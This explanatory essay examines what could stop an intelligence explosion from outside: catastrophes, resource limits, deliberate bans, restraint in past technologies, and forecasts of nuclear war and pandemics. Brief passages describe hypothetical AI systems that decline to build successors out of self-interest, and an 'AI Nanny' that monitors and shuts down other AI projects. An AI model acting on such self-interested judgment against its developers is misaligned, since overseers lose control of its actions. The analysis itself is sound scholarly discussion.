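# What could stop an intelligence explosion from outside: catastrophe, scarce resources and deliberate halts

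## What is an intelligence explosion, and what counts as a situational defeater?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more intelligent one. John Campbell's short story "The Last Evolution" described machines designing ever cleverer machines as early as 1932, but the best-known argument that this would happen comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention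 that man need ever make".

Many writers call this event the singularity, a word that the novelist Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983 and that now has several meanings. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses it for Good's mechanism, which he separates from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without necessarily getting more intelligent. Suppose computers do the work of designing faster computers, and each doubling of speed takes two years of work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the computers now work twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. The laws of physics would cut the series short. Chalmers does not count speed alone as greater intelligence, though he thinks a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion would work well together.

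Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Chalmers says only that it will follow unless something prevents it, such as a war, a shortage or a government ban.

### The argument and its time limits

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human being. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

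1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers made the time clauses loose on purpose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he rounds to "within centuries", with perhaps an extra century added. He thought "soon after" could also reasonably mean "within years", but chose decades to be conservative. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he put the odds of it before 2100 at somewhat better than even. Because the intervals are so long, a depression or a regional war that delayed AI research by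 fifteen years would not make any of the premises false, which is one reason to distinguish delay from defeat.

Chalmers bases the first premise on the prospect of simulating a human brain and on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He bases the second on the observation that engineers can usually improve a method soon after it first works, and the third on Good's reasoning. These arguments are disputed. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his original article, and counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical and about four as wholehearted endorsements. The philosopher David Thorstad, a later critic, names Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among those who have since defended the hypothesis. The question of outside obstacles arises only if one grants the premises, at least for the sake of argument,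 because a process that could never run would not need to be stopped.

The words "absent defeaters" matter in the step from AI+ to AI++. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, human or artificial, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each system AIₙ then creates a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If the chain goes on long enough, it reaches AI++.

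Each step in the chain requires that AIₙ can build AIₙ₊₁ and that it actually does so. Chalmers derives the ability from the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis doesn't establish whether a system will use that capacity, and no fact about intelligence alone could. The qualifier "absent defeaters" supplies this second condition. By definition, systems exercise their capacities when there are no defeaters, so each generation builds the next.

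The qualifier has to hold for every generation. Chalmers also gives a version in ratios, in which each generation multiplies the relevant capacity by δ, so a hundredfold increase takes log_δ 100 generations. That is 49 generations if each is 10 per cent better than the last (δ = 1.1), and seven if each is twice as good. A longer sequence gives a reluctant government or machine more chances to refuse the next step. Whether a war or a pandemic interrupts the sequence depends less on the number of generations than on how many years they take.

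### What makes something a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". He rejects a looser definition, on which a defeater is anything that would prevent a singularity, because it would make his conclusion nearly trivial. The conclusion would then be that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it, and the same could be said of almost any outcome, even a very unlikely one.

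Under the narrower definition, a defeater is something that prevents people from using a capacity they have to build better systems. If intelligence has a ceiling slightly above the human level, nobody has the capacity to build a superintelligence, so there is nothing for a defeater to block and one of the premises of Chalmers's argument is false. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories would be a defeater, because it would stop people from using a capacity they had. All three premises would still hold, so someone who expects such a war may accept the whole argument and still not expect an intelligence explosion.

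The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the 26 commentators, came close to that position when he suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might finish humanity off before any singularity. Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. Prinz also suggested that if human beings live in a computer simulation, its superintelligent makers may destroy them before they become a threat. Chalmers disputed this, arguing that most simulations would probably run with nobody watching, and that an unwatched simulation poses little danger to its makers. His reply about ordinary disasters is a fair defence of the argument, but forecasters can do little with a conclusion that holds only absent defeaters until someone estimates how likely the defeaters are.

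Defeaters are one of three kinds of obstacle in Chalmers's scheme, which he sums up as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Structural obstacles, another of the three, are failures of self-amplification. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, or people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves. Or returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If gains keep halving like this, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

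A correlation obstacle arises if growth in one capacity doesn't increase the capacities people care about. Programming ability might explode, for example, while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stays roughly where it was. With a manifestation obstacle, or defeater, the capacity to build better systems exists, would grow from one generation to the next and would increase other capacities too, but it goes unused.

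### Circumstances, motives and two hard cases

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones based on his view of capacity. He assumes that someone with the capacity to do something will do it, given sufficient motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. So if a capacity goes unused, either the motivation was missing or the circumstances were unfavourable. A motivational defeater is a lack of will to create more intelligent systems, or a will not to create them. A situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance, such as a disaster. The distinction is clear for a nuclear war that destroys chip factories, because the obstacle is the destruction and not a lack of motivation.

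Shortages are harder to classify. Suppose a developer has a design for the next generation of AI systems and the staff to build them, but cannot get the chips. We could say that the developer has the capacity to build them, just as a pianist can play a sonata even while the piano is away for repair. The shortage is then a situational defeater, because it keeps the developer from using a capacity it has. But building a modern AI system consists largely of running enormous computations, so we could also say that a developer that cannot run them lacks the capacity to build the system. On that view, the shortage is not a situational defeater, because there is no capacity for it to block.

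Chalmers says in a footnote that the line between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances that show it was never there is blurry, and that resource limits might fall on either side. He adds that this will not matter much for his purposes. In practice, he treats resource limits as situational defeaters. His 2010 paper discusses them alongside disasters, and his 2012 reply describes situational defeaters as "catastrophes and resource limitations".

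Whether a shortage counts as a defeater affects what a stalled world shows about Chalmers's argument. If it does count, a world that stalls for lack of chips is no evidence against his conclusion, which covers only worlds without defeaters. If the shortage instead shows that the capacity was missing, the same world counts against his premises. The classification makes no difference to predicting what will happen. A useful test is whether restoring an ordinary supply would let the work continue without any new discovery. A blockade that interrupts chip shipments passes this test, so it is clearly situational. If the next generation needed more energy than any civilisation could ever collect, no restored supply would help, and the limit would be closer to a structural one.

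The other hard case is what Chalmers calls active prevention, the use of legal, financial or military means to stop people from developing AI or AI+. He lists it as a motivational defeater, alongside disinclination, presumably because that category includes contrary motivation as well as absent motivation. A society that bans AI+ has a contrary motivation, since it could build AI+ or let its companies build it but has decided not to.

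Whether an obstacle is motivational or situational depends on whose motivation is in question. Suppose a company's engineers are able and eager to train the next system, but the government has cut the power to its data centres and threatened its directors with prison. The company has the will to continue, but its surroundings stop it, as a flood would. The ban is therefore motivational for the society that enacts it and situational for the company that has to obey it. An AI system can be in the company's position too. If it would build its successor given the chance, but its developer decides to stop, that decision is an outside obstacle for the system, even though it is motivational for the developer. Deliberate halts therefore belong among the outside obstacles, along with disasters and shortages, however Chalmers classifies them.

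An AI system's own unwillingness to build a successor is not a situational defeater. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously. He suggests that designers might build AI+ systems to be disinclined to create successors, or that the systems might be intelligent enough to realise that successors are not in their interests. In both cases the obstacle lies inside the chain, in the system that would build the next one. How likely such unwillingness is depends on the machines' motives, so it cannot be estimated from the frequency of wars or the supply of chips.

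An AI system that stops another is a different case. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would monitor and prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. For a project it shut down, the nanny would be an unfavourable circumstance. Chalmers doubted that it would arrive in time. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI system of equal intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time it was ready, and a single breakaway project could make the effort worse than useless. He also considered the reply that no motivational defeater can last, because one AI+ that greatly values creating its successors is enough to start the chain. He granted that this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but if other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to control it and prevent AI++.

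### When defeaters can strike, and which are likeliest

Chalmers allows for defeaters before AI, between AI and AI+, and between AI+ and AI++. He cannot exclude that a global war or an accident with self-replicating nanomachines will end technological progress before AI or AI+ arrives, or that artificial systems will cause such a disaster themselves. The stage matters because it affects who does the development work. Before AI exists, only people do it, so an obstacle only has to stop them. Afterwards machines can do part of the work, and eventually perhaps all of it, so an obstacle has to stop them as well. Machines may also be better than people at getting around obstacles. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy, but he expects AI+ systems to find new ways of exploiting the resources available.

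Chalmers is inclined to think manifestation obstacles are the most serious of the three kinds, and that motivational defeaters are the most likely defeaters. He offers these opinions briefly, without probabilities, and adds that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters at all. Outside obstacles still matter under this ranking, because his motivational defeaters include active prevention, which is an outside obstacle for the developers it stops. He finds it entirely possible that people will attempt prevention, but not obvious that it could succeed indefinitely.

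The stages are also less distinct than their labels suggest. Chalmers notes that a system with much less overall intelligence than a human could start the recursive process if it could improve itself or design better successors. The same reasoning applies to narrower capacities such as programming ability. In 2010 he thought that humans were the clearest example of a system able to start such a process, and that it was not obvious that anything less intelligent could. The timing of a defeater should therefore be judged by how much of the work of building AI machines already do.

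### AI research by machines in late 2026

By December 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research and development. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tracks how often its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, finish the research work that staff give them. Its November figures (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026; summarised in The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026) show that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to delegate. The agents also failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen,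 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release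 a system, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The report also says that OpenAI has met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

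## When does an obstacle block an intelligence explosion, and when does it only delay one?

Suppose a war destroyed the world's chip factories and AI research took a hundred years to recover. Anyone who had forecast an intelligence explosion for this decade would be wrong. Chalmers, who allowed centuries, could still be roughly right. The delay would not refute the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen eventually, because that claim sets no date.

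Almost any serious obstacle threatens the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen by some date, but very few threaten the claim that it will ever happen. Chalmers's argument lies between these two claims. He allowed "within decades" for the step from AI to AI+, and a hundred-year interruption would far exceed that, but his premise would still hold because it includes the condition "absent defeaters". An outright prediction that superintelligence will arrive has no such condition.

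In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks people who doubt that machine intelligence and other radical technologies will arrive whether they doubt that these are feasible or only that they will come soon. Someone confident that nobody will build superintelligence within 50 years may be much less confident about 200 years, or 10,000.

An obstacle defeats the undated claim only if it lasts as long as there is anyone who could do the work, or returns so often that nobody has time to finish between interruptions. A recession, a five-year moratorium or an export ban on chips fails this persistence requirement. Different obstacles could meet it together, such as a war, then a shortage, then a ban, but only if every gap between them was too short to finish the work.

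### Obstacles that could last for ever

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and "posthumanity", his term for a condition in which technology or wealth has radically changed human life. An intelligence explosion would lead to posthumanity, so it never happens in the other three futures. Civilisation could plateau because it ran into a limit or because people chose to stop. An intelligence explosion could therefore be permanently blocked by extinction, endlessly recurring collapse, a permanent resource ceiling or permanent prevention.

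Human extinction is the simplest case because it is permanent. Bostrom distinguishes dying out from being replaced by a successor species or life form. The distinction matters because human extinction would not end an intelligence explosion if machines able to do AI research survived.

An endless cycle of collapse would be hard to sustain. Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on. Worldwide collapses would have to keep happening, and their cause would have to strike every advanced civilisation, including the prudent ones. No civilisation could have a realistic chance of counteracting it, yet it could never be strong enough to kill everybody. Bostrom says this would take a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", which would work like a thermostat to keep civilisation's level of development within a narrow range. He also finds it hard to think of a collapse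 that people would survive but could never rebuild from. Even if civilisation recovered, the survivors' descendants might not return to AI research.

A resource limit that only restricts the rate of supply can delay an intelligence explosion but not block it. If a project needs a total amount of computation W, and the world can supply C a year, the project takes W/C years. Cutting the supply to a tenth makes the project take ten times as long, but it still finishes. The limit blocks the project only if there is too little supply to run the next system at all, or if the supply runs out before the work is done. Even then, the project stays blocked only if researchers never learn to manage with less. Chalmers thought that foreseeable energy supplies would probably suffice for many generations of AI+, and that roughly the same was true of money.

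Bostrom similarly argues that a long series of hard technical steps means only that the work will take a long time. A permanent plateau would require a different sort of difficulty, for example if the necessary machines were so complex and intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. The difficulty would also have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. Preventing an intelligence explosion would not require blocking all these routes, but a barrier of this sort would still be one of Chalmers's structural obstacles rather than an unfavourable circumstance.

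That leaves permanent prevention, which Bostrom thinks faces four difficulties. Enough people have to become unwilling to continue, despite a strong trend toward innovation. Their decision has to bind every country and every underground group. It has to last for tens of thousands of years and longer. And the means of achieving this must not themselves produce a posthuman condition, as worldwide mind control or intensive global surveillance might.

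The last difficulty counts against a plateau but not against a permanent ban on AI. A world government that watched every data centre and chip factory might change human life so much that Bostrom would call the result posthuman, but it would still have prevented an intelligence explosion. He gives a plateau somewhat better odds of lasting than recurrent collapse, because a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance might keep everything as it is.

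### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom also offers a general reason to doubt that prevention could be permanent, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding and politics affect which capabilities come first, but not which ones people end up with. Researchers eventually reach a neglected technology by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes it so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

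A ban on AI development therefore gets harder to enforce as the rest of science advances. Inspectors may be able to police development while it requires giant data centres and billions of dollars. After a century of progress in ordinary computing and neuroscience, a small group might be able to do the same work in a warehouse.

Bostrom offers this as a conjecture and describes two ways it could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that people never manage to develop it, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

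In the case of catastrophes, the conjecture's condition that development does not cease assumes the very thing at issue. A final catastrophe would end development, so the conjecture implies nothing about a world in which one occurs, and citing it against someone who expects extinction would be circular. Bostrom notes that a person could accept the conjecture and still expect development to stop.

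The conjecture applies only if development does not cease, so its implications for a ban on AI depend on what counts as ceasing. If a ban on AI alone counts, the conjecture amounts to little more than the near-truism that people eventually get whatever they keep trying to get. Bostrom means the wider reading, in which the conjecture still applies if one field stops while research in general continues. On that reading, the conjecture is a substantive prediction that a ban on AI would eventually fail, and it needs evidence.

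Even on that reading, the conjecture is only about which capabilities are obtained, and Bostrom says that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that anyone will use it. If knowing how to build AI++ counts as having the capability, the conjecture is consistent with a world in which everybody knows how and nobody does it. Chalmers's defeaters are reasons why capabilities go unused.

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, defends a bolder view in its essay "The future of AI is already written". It argues that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers overwhelming economic or military advantages, but that forgoing it altogether "seems to be beyond our capabilities". Its main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Luke Drago quotes the essay at length in *Technocalvinism* to rebut it.

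Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, answers with technologies that people knew about but didn't use. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. One could reply that Mexico City is full of cars today, but Drago thinks this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because any missing technology can count as still on its way. He adds that adopting a technology from elsewhere is not the same as inventing it.

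Drago is right that no finite stretch of history could refute the claim that something will happen eventually, but that doesn't make the claim empty. A physicist has good grounds for saying that a radioactive atom will eventually decay, because its chance of decaying each year doesn't shrink. A defender of completion needs a similar reason to think that the chance of success doesn't shrink. Drago's point about spread matters less for an intelligence explosion than for wheels, since an intelligence explosion has to start only once, in one place. His objection is stronger when he says that Mechanize judges whether a technology was decisive by whether people built it. Bostrom's conjecture is open to the same objection, because a defender could count a capability as "important" and "basic" only if people went on to obtain it.

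Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and that it neglects valuable ones too. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. The US drug regulator banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was designed but never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas suspects that the true number of such cases is higher, since few people remember weapons that were never built.

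These lists show that restraint is common, but few of the cases on them test the conjecture. Some were only delays. The ban on strep A trials ended, and weavers got the flying shuttle, which Maas also mentions, in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving without it. Some states dropped their nuclear programmes, but nuclear weapons still exist. Nobody built Teller's bomb, but smaller bombs can already destroy cities, so probably no basic capability is missing. Many countries hold back from editing human genes without any explicit agreement, yet Grace notes that someone in China did it to babies and went to prison. One such breach might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Human cloning is a better candidate for something that the whole world could do and doesn't, but a few decades of abstention is weak evidence about what would happen over ten thousand years.

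Restraint of past technologies came more easily where development was long and uncertain and yielded nothing profitable along the way, where one institution controlled the technology, or where the public disliked it. Maas judges these features weak or absent in AI, and he does not claim that the past offers a blueprint for it.

### How often would disasters have to strike?

A simple model shows how demanding the persistence requirement is for disasters. Suppose that an attempt to bring about an intelligence explosion needs T years without serious disturbance. Disasters bad enough to send research back to the start arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that none arrives in T years, so that the attempt succeeds, is

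s = exp(−λT).

If a disaster happens, it is final with probability q, meaning that nobody ever tries again. Otherwise a new attempt begins from scratch, with the same prospects as the first.

Let P be the chance that some attempt eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability s. It fails without ending everything with probability (1 − s)(1 − q), and the chance of eventual success from that point is P again. So

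P = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)P.

Collecting the terms in P gives

P = s / (s + q(1 − s)).

With illustrative values of λ = 1 per cent a year, T = 20 years and q = 5 per cent, s is about 0.82. That means there is about an 18 per cent chance that a disaster spoils the first attempt. But P is about 0.99, because most disasters in this model are survivable and most second attempts succeed.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by s gives P = 1/(1 + qN), where N = exp(λT) − 1 is the average number of resets before a success if no disaster is ever final. With the numbers above, N is only 0.22. For P to fall to one half, qN must equal 1, so N must be 20. That requires λT = ln 21, or about 3.04, which with T = 20 means a resetting disaster every 6.6 years on average.

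| Average gap between disasters | Undisturbed years needed | Share of disasters that are final | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 20 | 5% | 99% |
| 100 years | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 years | 20 | 100% | 82% |
| 100 years | 300 | 5% | 51% |
| 6.6 years | 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 6.6 years | 20 | 0% | 100% |

Even if every disaster permanently ended the attempt, the chance of success would be 82 per cent at one disaster a century. The length of the attempt matters more, because a project that needs 300 years without a disaster would be much less likely to succeed at the same rate.

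The last row is the case of endless collapse. Disasters come every 6.6 years but none is final, so success is certain, after an average of about 130 years plus recovery time. Bostrom reached the same result without the arithmetic. If every cycle has some chance of breaking the pattern, then "with probability one" the pattern will eventually end, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. If successive attempts have chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, one of them is still certain to succeed, but if the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, there is a 29 per cent probability that none ever does, even with no final disaster.

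The model's weakest assumption is that its rates are constant. Disasters could become more frequent with new weapons or rarer with better defences. Later attempts could be slower than the first if earlier ones had used up the easily reached fuel and ore, or faster if books and machines had survived. The survivors might also decide not to try again, which the model can represent only as a larger q.

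The model also has no deadline, and adding one changes the numbers considerably. With λ, T and q as in the first row of the table, and with research restarting immediately after each disaster, the chance of success is 82 per cent within 20 years, 90 per cent within 30 and 97 per cent within 40. If recovery from each disaster takes a century, all three figures are 82 per cent, because any disaster pushes success beyond 40 years. The recovery time has no effect on whether success ever comes. Ordinary disasters therefore matter when forecasting success by a given date, but the chance that success ever comes depends mostly on final ones.

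### How reliable would a ban have to be?

The same reasoning applies to a ban on building more capable AI. If the ban has a chance h of lapsing each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each year, it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving that long, the yearly chance of lapsing has to be about 0.1 per cent.

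Over the periods Bostrom has in mind, even a ban with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of lapsing is almost certain to lapse. Its chance of lasting ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000. If a ban needs all five of its member states, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of withdrawing every year, its chance of lasting a century is below 1 per cent. In practice, states don't act independently. One withdrawal may prompt others, or the remaining members may force the state that left to rejoin.

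The yearly chance that the ban will lapse could rise as computing gets cheaper, as the completion conjecture suggests, or fall if abstaining from AI became an unquestioned habit. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every 50 years, the ban has about a 48 per cent chance of lasting for ever. This example meets Bostrom's condition about shrinking chances, and it shows that permanent prevention is mathematically possible. Its defenders have to explain why the risk of lapse would keep falling quickly.

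A lapse in the ban leads to an intelligence explosion only if someone finishes the remaining work before governments restore the ban. The calculation for disasters therefore applies again, with restorations in place of disasters. Suppose governments take five years on average to restore a lapsed ban. If 20 years of work remain, the chance that someone completes it during a single lapse is exp(−4), or about 2 per cent. If two years remain, the chance is exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent. Starting a ban early can therefore leave room for several brief lapses, whereas the first lapse may be enough for an intelligence explosion if the work is nearly done when the ban starts. These figures assume that the work done during a lapse is lost when the ban returns. Chips and published methods would probably remain, so each lapse would leave less work for the next.

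### What a delay can change

An obstacle that only delays an intelligence explosion may still matter a great deal. Grace says people who think about AI risk tend to treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. She calls this a mistake, because a temporary delay can be long enough to change who builds the systems and how well prepared the builders are.

Drago argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. He argues that developers could likewise build defences against cyberattacks before the attacks arrive. This is compatible with Bostrom's completion conjecture, which concerns which capabilities are eventually developed, not their order.

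Chalmers's "cautious intelligence explosion" is a delay of this sort. Designers would make the first AI and AI+ systems unwilling to build successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He says this is very far from foolproof but might make a good outcome more likely.

A familiar objection to delay is that a less careful rival may get there first. Grace built a spreadsheet model of a race between two developers. In one example, an AI system built without any safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to use a victory badly. If the other developer switches entirely to safety work, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero, but half of that safety work also benefits the rival. In the model, the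 developer should still put everything into safety, because making the rival's system half safe is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and concludes only that it is not obvious whether to speed up or slow down.

If superintelligence would cure diseases and slow ageing, delaying it would also cause deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to human-level capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).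 He says in a prefatory note that he left out the impersonal question of which timing would minimise existential risk. Olle Häggström regards the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The omission matters because a few years' delay considerably harms existing people but takes very little from the long-term future if it makes catastrophe less likely. The pause that Bostrom recommends also has a practical problem. It would come when almost all the work was done, when even a brief lapse in the pause is most likely to give someone enough time to finish.

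## How likely is it that a global catastrophe comes first?

The likelihood depends on what counts as a catastrophe. To prevent an intelligence explosion, a disaster has to stop frontier AI research (work on the most capable systems) for years in every country that does it. If it closes the laboratories in only one country, rivals elsewhere will carry on, and closing all of them for three months would delay the research by only about three months.

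COVID-19 came nowhere near stopping AI development. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and governments closed offices, schools and borders across most of the world. But AI researchers worked from home. OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made its breakthrough in predicting protein shapes that November. Corporate investment in AI rose 40 per cent in 2020, to about $68 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

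Even the Second World War, which killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, sped up the development of computers. Britain built Colossus to break German ciphers, and the US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of artillery shells. A war that leaves one rich country's industry intact may well accelerate any research with military value.

Death tolls are a poor guide to which disasters would stop AI research. The work depends on a small number of chip factories and data centres, and on the few thousand specialists who know how to use them. A war that destroyed these could stop the research while killing far fewer people than COVID-19 did. But forecasters nearly always define catastrophes by deaths, with thresholds from 1,000 to almost everyone alive. Of these thresholds, the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is perhaps the closest match for a disaster that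 would stop AI research, since few economies could keep building data centres after losses on that scale.

### Nuclear war

The best-known forecasts for such an event come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) made individual forecasts, argued over them in teams and then revised them. The institute reports that the median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median among 13 nuclear specialists was 8 per cent. For the same event by 2030, the medians were 0.5 and 1 per cent.

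A later survey used a lower threshold and many more specialists. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Participants with high forecasts cited proliferation, the decay of arms control and conflicts between nuclear powers. Those with low forecasts cited deterrence and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945, and some thought that only an extensive exchange aimed at major cities could kill so many people.

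The two groups of superforecasters gave estimates that are hard to reconcile. In 2022 they gave a 1.8 per cent chance by 2050 of an event that would kill at least 800 million people. In 2024 they gave a 1 per cent chance by 2045 of an event that would kill at least 10 million, which ought to be more likely. Different people answered, and the end dates are five years apart, but the mismatch shows that a twofold difference between such estimates means little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a more extreme case from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

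Older surveys asked about smaller events and got higher probabilities. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar polled 79 security specialists, whose median forecast was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, equivalent to 2.2 per cent a year. No attack occurred, an outcome that had an 80 per cent chance under that forecast.

A yearly rate is also an average, and the risk is much higher in some years than in others. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three. According to Bunn, US agencies in 2022 saw a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. A single nuclear weapon used in Ukraine would not have closed an AI laboratory in California, but it could have led to a war that did. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*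 gives a forecast of 0.35 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, which the forecasters thought similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

Conditions have worsened since those surveys. India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May 2025, using drones and missiles against each other for the first time. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' security board complains that nuclear adversaries are holding almost no talks on strategic stability. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the world had about 12,187 warheads in January, and the long decline in that total is likely to reverse. These developments are a reason to raise the 2024 figures, but neither organisation gives a probability that would show by how much.

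### Pandemics and natural disasters

Natural pandemics at least have a historical record. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that XPT teams most often put the rate of diseases that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year, which implies a 20 to 24 per cent chance of one by 2100. Most forecasters went lower, because vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance have made such a death toll less likely. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 1.8 per cent chance that a pathogen of any origin would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and engineered pathogens accounted for 0.8 points of that.

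The philosopher Toby Ord is much more worried about engineered pandemics than about natural ones or nuclear war. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years, but AI accounts for 1 in 10. He gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He discusses these figures in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

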